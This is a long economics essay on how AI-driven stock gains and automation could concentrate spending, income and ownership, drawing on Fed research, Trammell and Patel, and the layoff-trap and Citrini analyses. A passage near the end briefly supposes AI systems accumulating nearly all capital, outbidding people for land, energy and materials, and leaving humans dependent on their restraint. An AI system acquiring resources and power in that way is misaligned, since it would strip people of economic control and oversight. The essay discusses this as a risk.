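Stock gains start to affect spending within a quarter but take one to two years to have their full effect, according to research by Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek cited by the consultancy RSM.

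Even the largest of these amounts would change the distribution of spending only slightly. If the top tenth of households does 35% of all spending and also does all of the extra spending, its share would rise to 35.3% with an MPC of 1 cent and to 36.2% with an MPC of 4 cents.

The highest estimates come from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, and they have changed a lot. Its *US wealth effects are packing a larger punch than ever* (2025), published that March, put the effect at 14 cents per dollar of financial wealth. By autumn the firm's figure for stocks was 5 cents. Its *US Wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* (2026) gives 4 cents for stocks and 2 cents for housing, whereas the Fed finds a larger effect for housing than for stocks.

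The 5-cent figure may also be partly a mix-up of units. Fortune (2025) reported the estimate both as a 0.05% rise in consumer spending for every 1% rise in stock wealth and as 5 cents per dollar, which are not the same. In late 2025, 1% of stock wealth was about $560 billion and 0.05% of consumer spending was about $11 billion, so the percentage version works out to about 2 cents per dollar. If the firm estimated the percentages, the gap with the Fed is much smaller than it looks.

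### Which households do the extra spending

If the Fed's MPCs are right for each group, a rise in AI stocks would make spending slightly more equal rather than widen the gap. According to RSM's reading of a chart in the Fed note, the top fifth contributes 0.65 cents of spending per dollar of stock wealth and the other four fifths contribute 1.49 cents, so the top fifth accounts for only 30% of the extra spending from a rally. It would have to receive more than 90% of the gain to account for even half.

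RSM concluded the opposite, that 75 cents of every dollar of this spending comes from the top fifth, because it treated the two contributions as if they were each group's MPC and then multiplied them by ownership a second time.

RSM's conclusion may still be closer to the truth than the Fed's split. At an MPC of 7.5 cents, a worker whose retirement account rises by $5,000 would spend another $375 a year, which seems unlikely because the money is hard to withdraw before retirement. If every group spent the same 1 cent of each extra dollar of stocks, the top fifth would do over 80% of the extra spending, in line with its share of the stocks. The evidence for the total effect is stronger than the evidence for how it divides between rich and poor.

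People seem to be cashing in some of their gains. Peck and Phillips report that the share of JPMorgan Chase customers taking more out of investment accounts than they put in has doubled since 2019. The share rose in every age and income group, led by high-income people aged 65 and over. The figure is a share of customers, not of dollars, so it is hard to turn into a marginal propensity to consume.

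### Testing the larger claims

In January 2026 Innes McFee, the chief executive of Oxford Economics, said that AI had raised US household wealth by more than 7%, mostly for people with high incomes. *Get used to the K-shaped economy* (Pringle, 2026) reports the estimate without its method, so it is hard to know how the firm separated AI from other influences on share prices. Household wealth was about $183 trillion in early 2026, and a 7% gain would account for roughly $12 trillion of that. If households spend an extra 1 cent a year for each dollar of added wealth, the gain would support $120 billion of yearly spending, or 0.5% of consumption. At Oxford Economics' own figure of 4 cents, it would support $480 billion, or 2.1%.

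An earlier estimate falls inside that range. JPMorgan's economists calculated in October 2025 that gains in 30 AI-linked stocks were driving about $180 billion of consumer spending a year, according to Axios' *JPMorgan* (2025).

McFee also expects the wealth effect to help keep the economy K-shaped until about 2035. The gain so far isn't enough for that, because a one-time rise in wealth lifts its owners to a higher level of spending and then stops widening the gap between their spending and everyone else's. For the gap to keep widening by the same amount, AI would have to add about another $12 trillion to the value of shares over each similar period, and the new gains would have to go to the same people.

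Some economists give wealth a much larger role in recent growth. Krishna Guha of the investment bank Evercore ISI told Peck and Phillips that wealth effects now drive half of all growth in consumption. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, calculates in the newsletter econjared that a $15 trillion rise in the stock market over a year would add more than $500 billion to spending, at 3.5 cents per dollar of gains. That could support Guha's estimate, since it is about half of the growth in consumer spending if spending is growing at 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. At 1 cent per dollar, the share is about a seventh, and Bernstein notes that the effect takes years to come through.

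Zandi attributes the gap between the top fifth's spending and everyone else's to the wealth effect, and much of the recent gain in wealth to AI stocks. If the top fifth does 60% of about $22 trillion of spending, its 4% real growth in the year to the first quarter of 2026 added about $530 billion, based on Zandi's figures.

Household stocks were worth $63 trillion at the end of that year. If they rose 18% over the year, as the holdings of the richest 0.1% did, they gained about $9.6 trillion. At Zandi's two cents per dollar, that gain would produce about $190 billion of spending. Even if the top fifth did all of that spending, it would explain only a little over a third of the $530 billion. At one cent per dollar, it would explain less than a fifth. The rest must have another explanation, such as faster pay growth at the top or errors in Moody's estimate of the group's spending.

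### What a fall in AI stocks would do

In mid-November 2026 the S&P 500 was about 5% below its October peak. Economists interviewed for Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026) expected shareholders to become more cautious if prices kept falling, but one said it would take a serious decline to have a big impact on spending. On Econbrowser, Chinn also finds a small effect. He assumes that households cut spending by 2.6 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, so a $3 trillion loss, about what the market had lost in one week, would reduce consumption by $80 billion, less than 0.4% of the total.

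*Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), written for the Atlanta Fed, examines much larger falls. The S&P 500 has dropped by more than 25% five times since the mid-20th century, and its price relative to long-run earnings is now close to its peak in the internet boom. The paper projects "substantive" declines in consumption if the index falls by 25%, 35% or 50%. The table applies two MPCs to these scenarios, assuming that the $74 trillion of household stocks falls by the same percentage as the index.

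| Fall in stocks | Wealth lost | Spending cut at 1 cent | Spending cut at 3 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $18.5 trillion | $185 billion (0.8%) | $555 billion (2.5%) |
| 35% | $25.9 trillion | $259 billion (1.2%) | $777 billion (3.5%) |
| 50% | $37 trillion | $370 billion (1.6%) | $1,110 billion (4.9%) |

Mitra and Rapach find that the response of consumption to the stock market has strengthened over time, which seems to contradict the Fed note. Both could be right. Each dollar of stock wealth may produce less spending than it used to, but households own so much more of it that a given percentage fall in stock prices reduces spending more. Their stocks are now worth more than three years of consumer spending.

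The economist Dean Baker is among those who expect a crash to cause a recession. In *Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (Baker 2026), he calculates that a 30% fall in stock prices would destroy $24 trillion of wealth. At the conventional estimate of 3 cents of spending per dollar of wealth, that would cut yearly consumption by $720 billion, a bit more than 2% of GDP. Baker also reports the main objection, from the economist Jason Furman, who argues that the effect since the pandemic looks more like 1 cent because consumption is not unusually high as a share of GDP, despite five years of huge stock gains. If so, the same crash would cut spending by $240 billion.

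Baker replies that people may have spent their gains on something the national accounts don't count as consumption. House prices have risen about 20% more than rents since the pandemic, but the accounts include only a home's rental value in consumption. If owners think of the extra cost as spending, they see about $530 billion a year of recorded saving as consumption. Baker admits this is speculative. Even if it is right, it suggests a crash would hit house prices first and reduce ordinary shopping by less than the figure of 3 cents per dollar implies.

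A fall in stock prices could do more harm than the table suggests. Oxford Economics finds that people cut spending more when stock prices fall than they raise it when prices rise, particularly on big purchases. A crash in AI stocks would probably stop much data center construction, on top of any fall in consumption.

### The Dallas Fed's simulated recessions

The concentration of spending among the rich could by itself make a downturn worse. Hoham and Yang tested this at the Dallas Fed with a model in which each household decides how much to spend and save based on its age, pay, wealth and expectations. They ran the model on households from the 2022 SCF and, to represent a less concentrated economy, on households from the 1998 SCF.

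In the benchmark, wages grow 1.2% a year and the number of households 0.8%, so total earnings grow about 2%. Hoham and Yang compared this with four bad versions of 2026:

1. Incomes do not grow, then recover in 2027.
2. Unemployment rises from 4% to 6%.
3. The return on assets falls from 4% to zero.
4. Unemployment rises to 6% and the return on assets falls to zero.

Higher unemployment reduced consumption only a little, because unemployment benefits and other transfers replaced part of the lost pay. Zero income growth reduced it somewhat more. The loss of asset returns had by far the largest effect of any single shock, and consumption fell "drastically".

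The 2022 population, with its greater concentration, cut its spending less than the 1998 population when the labor market weakened and more when asset returns disappeared, because its richest households live more on returns than on wages. When both shocks hit together, concentration added little to the drop in spending. Hoham and Yang conclude that concentration has made the economy only slightly more fragile.

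In the study, consumption fell sharply after the asset shock, and the difference between the two populations was small by comparison. The finding is about concentration and is not evidence that a stock market crash would be harmless.

The asset shock is mild compared with a crash. Losing a 4% return on about $196 trillion of household wealth for one year would cost around $8 trillion, less than half of what a 25% fall in stocks would destroy. The two populations are also fairly similar. The Dallas Fed estimates that the top fifth's share of spending rose only four points in three decades, and 1998 was in the middle of a stock boom.

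The direction of the effect is also uncertain. In the Dallas model, concentration makes consumption more sensitive to asset returns, but Beach and colleagues found that it makes consumption less sensitive to wealth because the rich spend so little of each extra dollar. The model's rich households plan over their whole lives and cut back when their lifetime wealth falls. The Fed note instead estimates how the top fifth's spending has moved with its wealth in the past, and finds that it has hardly moved at all. A rerun on the 2025 SCF would at least use households whose wealth already includes much of the AI gain.

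## The view that an economy can grow on the demand of a few

The Dallas Fed's simulations suggest that the concentration of spending makes the US economy only slightly more fragile. If so, a rich minority might be able to keep an economy growing more or less by itself. Three Citigroup strategists told the bank's clients in October 2005 that this was already happening. In *Plutonomy*, Kapur, Macleod and Singh (2005) coined that word for a country whose growth is "powered by and largely consumed by the wealthy few". They counted the United States, Britain and Canada as plutonomies, along with sixteenth-century Spain and 1920s America.

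The note was written for stock investors, many of whom worried that Americans saved too little and that the country borrowed too much abroad. Kapur and colleagues thought the worry came from studying an average consumer who did not exist. They argued that the rich had cut their saving because their assets had gained value, and could afford to keep saving less. The rich also received so much of the income that their choices outweighed everyone else's. Kapur and colleagues therefore advised investors to stop worrying and buy shares in companies that sell to the rich, such as the jeweler Bulgari.

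### The evidence for plutonomy

In the note, Kapur and colleagues relied on the SCF, in which the top 1% of households had 20% of income in 2000, and on Maki and Palumbo's finding that the top fifth stopped saving during the 1990s boom. The note contains no data on what households bought. It links the two sources with a hypothetical example. At first, each fifth of households gets $20 of an economy's $100 and saves 10% of it, so the country saves $10. Then the top fifth's income rises to $60 and its saving rate drops to 5%, while the other fifths get $10 each and save 11%. The country now saves only $7.40, although most households save a larger fraction of their income than before. In this example, the top fifth ends up doing 62% of the spending.

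Kapur later estimated that the richest fifth might have done 60% of US spending in 2005, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Tax Research UK's *Plutonomy* (2011). Applying the saving rates of 2000 to the top fifth's 58% share of income in the 2004 SCF, as reported in *Revisiting Plutonomy* (Kapur, Macleod and Singh, 2006), gives about the same result. If Kapur did it this way, the estimate relies on before-tax income, a flaw that Zandi corrected two decades later. Maki and Palumbo's own figure for 2000, based on disposable income, was 45.8%.

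The CE put the top fifth's share of spending at 39% in 2005, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *A Tough Recovery by Any Measure*. The CE still gives 39% and Zandi gives 60%, so the gap between the estimates has hardly changed in twenty years. Neither the CE's figures nor those of Kapur and Zandi show the top fifth gaining ground since 2005, though Kapur's figure was probably inflated by more than Zandi's, and a consistent series might show some rise. Estimates also differ widely among people who share the general view. Lisa Shalett of Morgan Stanley, quoted in Fortune, attributes 60% of spending to the top *two* fifths of households, while Zandi's figure for the same households is 77%.

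Kapur and colleagues at Citigroup correctly expected the rich to get richer, but they also expected saving rates to fall further as a result. In the 2010s saving rates did not fall further and spending fell short. Beach and colleagues at the Federal Reserve attributed the shortfall to the shift of wealth toward the rich. The Citigroup strategists also misjudged the dangers to plutonomy. In September 2006 they ranked a popular demand for a fairer share of wealth as the strongest short-term threat, ahead of financial collapse, which came two years later.

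The idea survived the crash. In 2009, according to a newspaper article copied in *Plutonomies redux*, Kapur expected new plutonomies to appear in China, Brazil, Russia and India. Bank of America Merrill Lynch's *Piketty and Plutonomy* (2014), written by Kapur's team at a new employer, repeated the definition and cited Piketty in support. Dayen (2025), writing in the magazine The American Prospect, applied the word "plutonomy" to Zandi's figure of 49.2% and argued that companies have little reason to charge less if their main buyers barely notice prices.

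Plutonomy is a weaker precedent for an AI economy than it looks, because the rich of 2005 were largely employees, whose spending depended on being paid to work. Kapur and colleagues noted that the top 0.1% lived mainly on income from capital in the early twentieth century, but that their gains since the mid-1980s came mostly from very large salaries.

### Who buys the output

GDP adds investment, government purchases and net exports to household consumption, and nothing in that sum requires the buyers to be numerous. Suppose, in an economy without government or foreign trade, that machines take over most of the work and output doubles:

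| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60 | $20 |
| Owners' income | $40 | $180 |
| Workers' consumption | $60 | $20 |
| Owners' consumption | $15 | $60 |
| Investment in machines | $25 | $120 |
| Total output | $100 | $200 |

Workers buy a third of what they used to, but all output is still sold because the owners spend $60 on themselves and $120 on more machines. Consumption falls from 75% of output to 40%.

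The sum always balances, even in the worst slump, because national accountants count unsold goods as investment in inventories. The table therefore shows only that growth without mass consumers is possible. For it to happen, the owners would have to want $180 worth of luxuries and machines, and people who expect concentrated gains to destroy the demand they depend on doubt that the owners would.

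The usual answer is that owners who run out of things to consume will invest. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel discussed this with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell in June 2026 (*Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*). Imas said that for the economy to shrink, owners would have to reach a hard limit on what they wanted to buy and also refuse to invest the money left over. Patel said it seemed crazy that anyone would stop building data centers just as AI became able to do all human work. He gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its profits as dividends and spend the money himself, but prefers to have the company build more data centers.

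Imas replied that this may not last. Rich industrialists have tended to accumulate capital first and then buy things with it, or build libraries, and if people tire of what machines produce, the return on further machines will fall and the rich will consume more. Trammell answered that a few exceptions are enough. Someone who never tires of accumulating will save more than everyone else and eventually own most of the wealth, so that person's tastes will determine what the economy produces. In the past, such fortunes broke up when the owner died and heirs squandered the money or a foundation gave it away.

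What the owners buy also affects whether GDP grows. GDP counts only final goods, meaning consumption and investment. If one AI company pays another for computing time and uses it up making something else, that payment adds nothing to GDP by itself, but buying a new data center does. So the AI companies in cousin_it's argument, which buy from one another instead of from people, could keep GDP growing only if much of what they bought was investment.

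### Why accumulation has not concentrated income before

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, makes the fullest case for growth through investment. It begins by explaining why Piketty's spiral of inequality has probably not happened so far.

Concentrated ownership makes incomes very unequal only if the asset earns a large share of national income. Two firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, and this hardly affects inequality. Capital, which means everything productive apart from labor, has earned between 20% and 40% of income in rich countries. How unequal incomes become depends on whether that share rises or falls as the rich accumulate more capital.

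Trammell and Patel say capital's share of income has tended to fall as capital accumulates, because capital needs workers. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands. Similarly, the owners of wells in a desert earn a lot while water is scarce, but if they all keep digging, the price of water falls faster than their sales grow and their total income drops.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which capital per worker rises when wages rise 1% relative to the cost of capital. When it is below 1, capital and labor are gross complements, and accumulating capital lowers the capital share. When it is above 1, they are gross substitutes, and the share rises. Each doubling of capital per worker multiplies the ratio of capital income to wages by

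2^(1 − 1/elasticity)

The table starts from a capital share of 40% and holds technology fixed. The two elasticities are only illustrations.

| Doublings of capital per worker | Capital share, elasticity 0.5 | Capital share, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 25% | 49% |
| 5 | 2% | 79% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 96% |

The actual share has done neither of these things. It stayed roughly constant for a very long time, because new technology made each worker more productive while capital accumulated, as if the number of hands had grown along with the number of hammers. (In US nonfarm business it has recently risen as high as 44%.)

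The evidence that capital and labor are complements is fairly strong. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the US. They also point out that most innovations save labor, whereas inventors would concentrate on improving robots if robots were equivalent to workers. With 100 workers and 1,000 equivalent robots, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better. And if capital could already produce without workers, growth should have sped up with each improvement in technology, but it has been steady in the leading economies.

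Piketty's evidence for the opposite view is that Britain and France had both less capital and a lower capital share in the mid-twentieth century. Trammell and Patel think heavy regulation of capital or Piketty's method of measurement could explain this. The anomaly disappears in one recalculation that leaves out housing and allows for depreciation.

### What full automation changes

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, possibly for very high wages, but their labor would no longer be necessary for production.

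The correction then stops working. Robots can build and operate more robots, so an extra robot needs no worker, and the return on capital no longer falls much as capital accumulates. An abundance of machines no longer raises wages. Income from capital can grow without limit while income from labor is tied to the number of people, so capital's share of income tends to 1.

Partial automation could instead raise the labor share, because demand for people's work would soar if they remained indispensable for some important goods. So the argument holds only if machines can do essentially everything.

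No product has reached that point. Trammell told Patel that across the whole supply chain of American computers and electronics, including the work that went into the machines that make them, capital gets only about half of the income. Trammell's forecast for the economy as a whole was also more cautious than the essay's. If people tired quickly of machine-made goods, they might spend most of their money on things they want a human to do, and the labor share could stay high. Trammell still thinks this less likely, because new products keep appearing. A Mongolian of several centuries ago, not foreseeing later products, might have expected people to spend everything on singers once horses and yurts were plentiful.

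### From a Gini coefficient of 0.42 to 0.95

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The essay gives three values for US income:

- 0.42 is its figure for income today, before redistribution. The Census Bureau's figure for money income before tax is higher, at about 0.49.
- 0.75 is the Gini coefficient of wealth. If the capital share rose to 1 and all capital gained equally, people's incomes would be proportional to their wealth, so the income coefficient would rise to the same level. The essay first gave 0.83, and Trammell changed it in January 2026 after the source went offline.
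- 0.95 is a guess at where income would settle if the gains went mainly to company shares. Shares are more concentrated than wealth as a whole, with a coefficient of at least about 0.9.

The difference between 0.75 and 0.95 comes largely from housing. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a house in Kansas City doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Most of its value comes from the building or from being near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both of these to matter less. For comparison, the highest Gini coefficient for income on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

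Inequality would stay at 0.95 only if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and escaped any shocks to their wealth. The rich save more and often earn more, so it would keep rising. When all income comes from capital, a fortune grows each year by its return multiplied by the fraction of income its owner saves. The following numbers are invented, but they show how fast the gap can open:

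| | Top tenth | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth at the start | $70 | $30 |
| Yearly return | 10% | 8% |
| Share of income saved | 70% | 30% |
| Yearly growth of wealth | 7% | 2.4% |
| Wealth after 50 years | $2,062 | $98 |

The top tenth's share of wealth rises from 70% to 95%. Everyone else falls far behind but still becomes more than three times as rich if prices do not change. This economy also does not depend on mass consumers. In the first year, 60% of its income goes into new capital, and the top tenth does 56% of the consumer spending.

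The gap in returns is the least certain number here. Trammell and Patel note that private companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, and that ordinary savers cannot easily invest in the AI start-ups among them. By June 2026 Trammell was less worried, saying that it was not very hard to own a share of the whole economy, that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public soon, and that AI itself might make it cheaper for companies to do so. But the spiral would occur even with equal returns. If everyone in the table earned 10%, the top tenth's fortune would still grow by 7% a year and the others' by 3%.

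Two forces that now limit inequality would also weaken. Poor countries catch up with rich ones by importing machines that make their plentiful workers more productive, but this won't help once workers add little to output. And a family that squandered its fortune could not regain it by working, so Trammell and Patel expect the rich to put their money in trusts that stop their descendants from spending it.

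### Taxing the owners

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop this, and that it would have to be close to global. Some of the usual objections to such taxes would carry less weight, since governments would no longer need to reward hard work, but others would carry more. Growth would come mainly from saving, so a tax that discouraged saving would slow growth permanently. Capital would also move between countries faster. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital, one raises its tax, and investors put all new money in the other. The other country would have twice as much capital after around a decade at a 5% return, but after a year at a 100% return.

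They think inheritance taxes would do less harm, because about half of what people leave behind is money they had meant to spend but died before using. They also suggest making it easier for small savers to pool their money, and forcing the very rich to spend a minimum amount, as US law already requires of charitable foundations. Taxes on land and natural resources would not be enough on their own, because such resources earn only about 5% of world income.

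Some economists replied that the government should tax consumption instead. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell accepts that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back to everyone in equal amounts, would not distort saving in an economy that runs on capital alone. But ownership would still end up completely concentrated. The choice depends on whether we care only about what people can buy or also about the power that comes with owning nearly everything.

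### Purchasing power and useful work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) agrees that an economy could grow without mass consumers, and treats this as the danger. Shops sell coffee to ordinary people because those people have money, which they get mainly by doing useful work. The labor share of US GDP has been around 60% for over a century, so workers could buy much of what they produced. If AI takes over the work and nobody redistributes the income, households lose purchasing power along with their wages.

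They also lose influence over what the economy makes, because consumers steer production through what they buy. As their share of spending shrinks, companies have less reason to make what they want. Eventually, most economic activity might consist of building computing infrastructure for purposes unrelated to people, even as GDP looked strong.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but control a dwindling part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In the second case, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and the supply chains for human necessities might shrink because other uses paid better. The fifty-year example above, in which everyone else's wealth triples at constant prices, does not account for this. If the price of food or land rose faster than 2.4%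 a year, those people's wealth would buy less of what they need most.

The paper describes mechanisms but gives no estimates, so it is hard to say how likely the absolute version is. Owning even a small share of a rapidly growing economy would protect a household considerably, but about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative net worth.

### Who would own the machines

The most basic objection to Trammell and Patel is that they take human ownership for granted. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the essay's unstated assumptions: people survive and thrive, they go on owning most of the capital, they can still make sensible decisions about it when machines are far smarter than they are, and courts respect property claims of any size forever. Mowshowitz thinks the conclusion follows from these assumptions ("Very, very obviously yes") but regards the assumptions as absurd.

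According to the argument about ownership, if the law lets AI systems own property, the best investors will be AI systems told to maximize returns, and they will end up with nearly all the capital. If the law forbids it, AI systems will find it hard to trade and the property system may stop working. Either way, human owners would depend on the restraint of AI systems that did not need them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that the owners' legal titles would not protect them.

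Trammell and Patel say they are working out what follows from Piketty's model in a world where capital drives growth, so they did not set out to defend these assumptions. Most of their mechanism also holds under Mowshowitz's objection, because wealth compounds the same way for any owner. An AI system that saved everything it earned would accumulate wealth faster than a human family that spent a third of its income. The objection therefore damages the forecast that the descendants of today's rich will own the future, but it hardly affects the claim that output can grow without mass consumers. In Mowshowitz's view, output could grow with hardly any human consumers.

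The economist Brian Albrecht has disputed the economics itself, including how far a capital tax would help workers.

The other disagreement is about redistribution. Mowshowitz does not think extreme inequality is a problem in itself, and would happily live in a world where other people owned galaxies if he were a thousand times richer and did not age. He worries instead that the rich turn money into power. Keeping everyone comfortable would cost little. In the example above, the top tenth's income after 50 years is $206 and everyone else's is about $8, so a 5% tax on the top tenth would more than double everyone else's income.

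It is less clear whether anyone would collect the tax. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if voters' labor had no value, because power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, and a society could deliberately let ordinary people keep enough of that power to be heard. Kulveit called this unconvincing in a comment under the essay, arguing that engineered viruses threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a government afraid of such attacks might prefer to have fewer citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Trammell and Patel warn against assuming that democracy will survive by default, but their tax depends on its survival.

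## The view that concentrated gains would destroy their own demand

An economy can grow without mass consumers only if owners spend or invest the income that workers lose. Several writers doubt that owners would do this quickly enough, or at all, and expect a slump that hurts owners as well as workers. The best-known version of this argument is a fictional memo dated June 30, 2028, which the investment research firm CitriniResearch published on February 22, 2026. In the memo, unemployment has just reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

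James van Geelen, who founded the firm, wrote the memo with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. They call it a scenario, not a prediction. In Fortune's newsletter for executives, Brady (2026) summed up the memo's question as what happens if AI is fantastic for profits but disastrous for demand.

### The Citrini scenario

In the story, AI coding tools are good enough by late 2025 for companies to threaten to build their own versions of software they rent, so they win large discounts. The software firms lose revenue, cut staff and spend part of the savings on AI, and companies in other industries soon do the same. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. So many office workers move into such jobs that pay falls there too, while people who still have good jobs save more in case they lose them. Sales drop, and companies respond by replacing more workers.

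Van Geelen and Shah call the result "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but does not circulate among households. In their scenario, workers' share of GDP falls from 56% in 2024 to 46%, and the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. Software companies then default on their loans, many of which life insurers hold. By 2028 lenders are worried about the $13 trillion home mortgage market, because even borrowers with excellent credit are losing the office jobs that paid for their loans.

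In the memo, the slump is so deep because the top tenth does so much of the spending. The memo puts their share above 50%, well over the 30–40% that the evidence supports, and claims that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. But by its own figures, white-collar workers do about 75% of discretionary spending, so if 2% of them stopped it altogether, the total would fall by only 1.5%. For a 3–4% drop, those who kept their jobs would also have to cut back by 2–3%, or the layoffs would have to fall on unusually big spenders. The memo describes both effects but gives no evidence for the size of either.

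The workers most exposed to AI also earn less than the memo implies. Jobs with high exposure pay about $33 an hour, or about $69,000 a year for full-time work, compared with $20 an hour in the least exposed jobs, according to Pew figures that Bayraktar cites. Even the memo's product manager would need a partner with a good salary to reach about $250,000, the threshold Lake gave for the top tenth in Moody's data.

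Investors still took the memo seriously. Linas reports in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that the Dow Jones index fell 821 points, with IBM down nearly 13%, the investment firm KKR 9%, and DoorDash, a delivery company the memo names as a victim, 6.6%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. New US tariffs, which took effect the same week, may also have contributed.

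The S&P 500 did reach a high in October 2026, as in the story, but by mid-November it was only about 5% lower.

### The AI Layoff Trap

Mitchell's *AI is is fast becoming another control tool of capitalism* restates an old Keynesian explanation of why companies would go ahead with layoffs even if they can see that layoffs will cost them customers. When one firm cuts wages, it lowers its costs and hardly affects its own sales. When every firm does it, sales fall everywhere, because wages are also the income that customers spend.

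Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, turn this into a model of automation. A number of identical firms, *N*, sell the same product. Each job costs a firm the wage *w* if a person does it and *c* if AI does it, so automating saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their pay on the product, and laid-off workers recover a fraction *η* of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits. Owners spend nothing on the product. Each automated job therefore reduces the industry's sales by

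ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms share sales equally, so a firm that automates a job loses only ℓ/N of sales, and its rivals lose the rest. Ignoring the cost of installing AI, it automates whenever

s > ℓ/N, which is the same as N > ℓ/s

The firms as a group gain only if the saving s is larger than ℓ. When s is between ℓ/N and ℓ, every firm automates and ends up poorer.

Suppose seven firms each pay a wage of $100, workers spend half their pay on the firms' product, and laid-off workers recover 30% of the pay they lose. Each automated job then reduces total spending on the product by $35, which is ℓ. If AI does the job for $80, the firm saves $20. A firm that automates alone loses $5 of sales per job, a seventh of the total, and comes out $15 ahead. If all seven automate, each loses $35 of sales per job and ends up $15 worse off than if none had. Each firm does better by automating whatever the others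 do, so neither foresight nor a promise to hold back changes the outcome.

Cheaper AI makes some automation good for the firms as a group, but competition still pushes them to automate more than that. As an illustration, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set the cost of AI at 30% of the wage, which saves $70 on a $100 wage. They also assume AI is harder to fit into some jobs than others. In the table, the cost of fitting it in rises steadily from zero for the easiest job to $100 for the hardest.

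| | Firms cooperate | Seven firms compete | Very many firms compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs automated | 35% | 65% | 70% |
| Gain in profit per original job | $6.13 | $1.63 | $0 |
| Workers' income per original job | $75.50 | $54.50 | $51.00 |

Workers and owners both do better if the firms cooperate. A monopolist would also stop at 35%, because it would bear the whole loss of sales. The problem gets worse if AI raises output as well as cutting costs, because each firm then also automates to take customers from its rivals, and those gains cancel out.

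### Why a tax on automation works and a tax on profits does not

A profit tax does not change any firm's decision in this model. If the government takes 20% of profits, a firm keeps 80% of what it earns at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same. The seven firms still automate 65% of their jobs. A universal basic income doesn't change their decisions either, because it adds the same amount to sales however many jobs they automate.

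A tax on each automated job does change the decision. The right amount is the loss that a firm imposes on its rivals:

tax = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

With seven firms, the tax is $30 per automated job, which cuts the saving from automating a job from $70 to $40. The firm still loses $5 of its own sales, so it stops automating when the cost of fitting AI into the next job reaches $35. That happens at 35% of jobs, the level the firms would have chosen together. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would raise *η* and reduce the tax needed later. If retraining worked so well that laid-off workers earned more than before, firms would automate too little, and the government should subsidize automation instead.

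This does not contradict Trammell and Patel's case for taxing capital. They want to stop wealth from concentrating, while Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want to stop firms from automating too much. Nobody saves or builds machines in the layoff model, so it cannot show how a tax on capital would affect growth. A profit tax could also pay for benefits that replace lost wages. An automation tax has practical problems because the government would have to measure automation firm by firm, and firms might move the work abroad.

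The model's weak point is its assumption that owners don't spend their profits on the product. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption in an extension. If AI costs nothing to install, automation stops reducing sales once owners spend at least ℓ/s of their profits on the product. In the example with a $70 saving, that threshold is half, the same fraction that workers spend. When installation costs are included, firms still automate too much, about 61% of jobs instead of 65%. The model therefore supports the claim of excessive automation better than the claim of a collapse in demand.

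The firms also sell everything they produce. In the basic model, output stays the same and the price falls until buyers take all of it. When seven firms compete, the price falls by $22.75 a unit. Buyers gain the money that firms lose, but the calculation of losses omits that gain because it counts only wages and profits in dollars. A worker who kept a job at $100 would be better off because of the lower price.

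Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that mass layoffs with falling profits would be the sign that the trap had taken effect, but that displacement has not yet reached the scale needed to test this. They describe a structural vulnerability and do not claim that a crisis is under way.

### Would owners pay to keep their customers?

*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) identifies which owners might support a basic income out of self-interest. In its model, people buy one of each good in a fixed order, starting with the most basic, until their money runs out. Mass-producing any good requires a fixed number of skilled workers, regardless of output, so it is profitable only if enough people can afford the good. When AI replaces those workers, everyone earns the same low wage, and the goods that only the middle class could afford lose their market.

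Suppose everyone earns $100, and each good sells for $10 and costs $5 to make. People buy ten goods, and each of the ten producers makes $5 per customer. The producer of the eleventh good makes nothing. Now the government taxes profits at one third and uses the revenue to pay everyone a basic income of $20. People can afford twelve goods. The producers of the eleventh and twelfth goods each make $3.33 per customer after tax, while the first ten producers' profits drop from $5 to $3.33.

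Owners as a group pay $20 in tax and get back $20 in sales, but only half of those sales are profit, so their total profit per customer falls from $50 to $40. This is a general problem with the idea that owners would fund their own customers.

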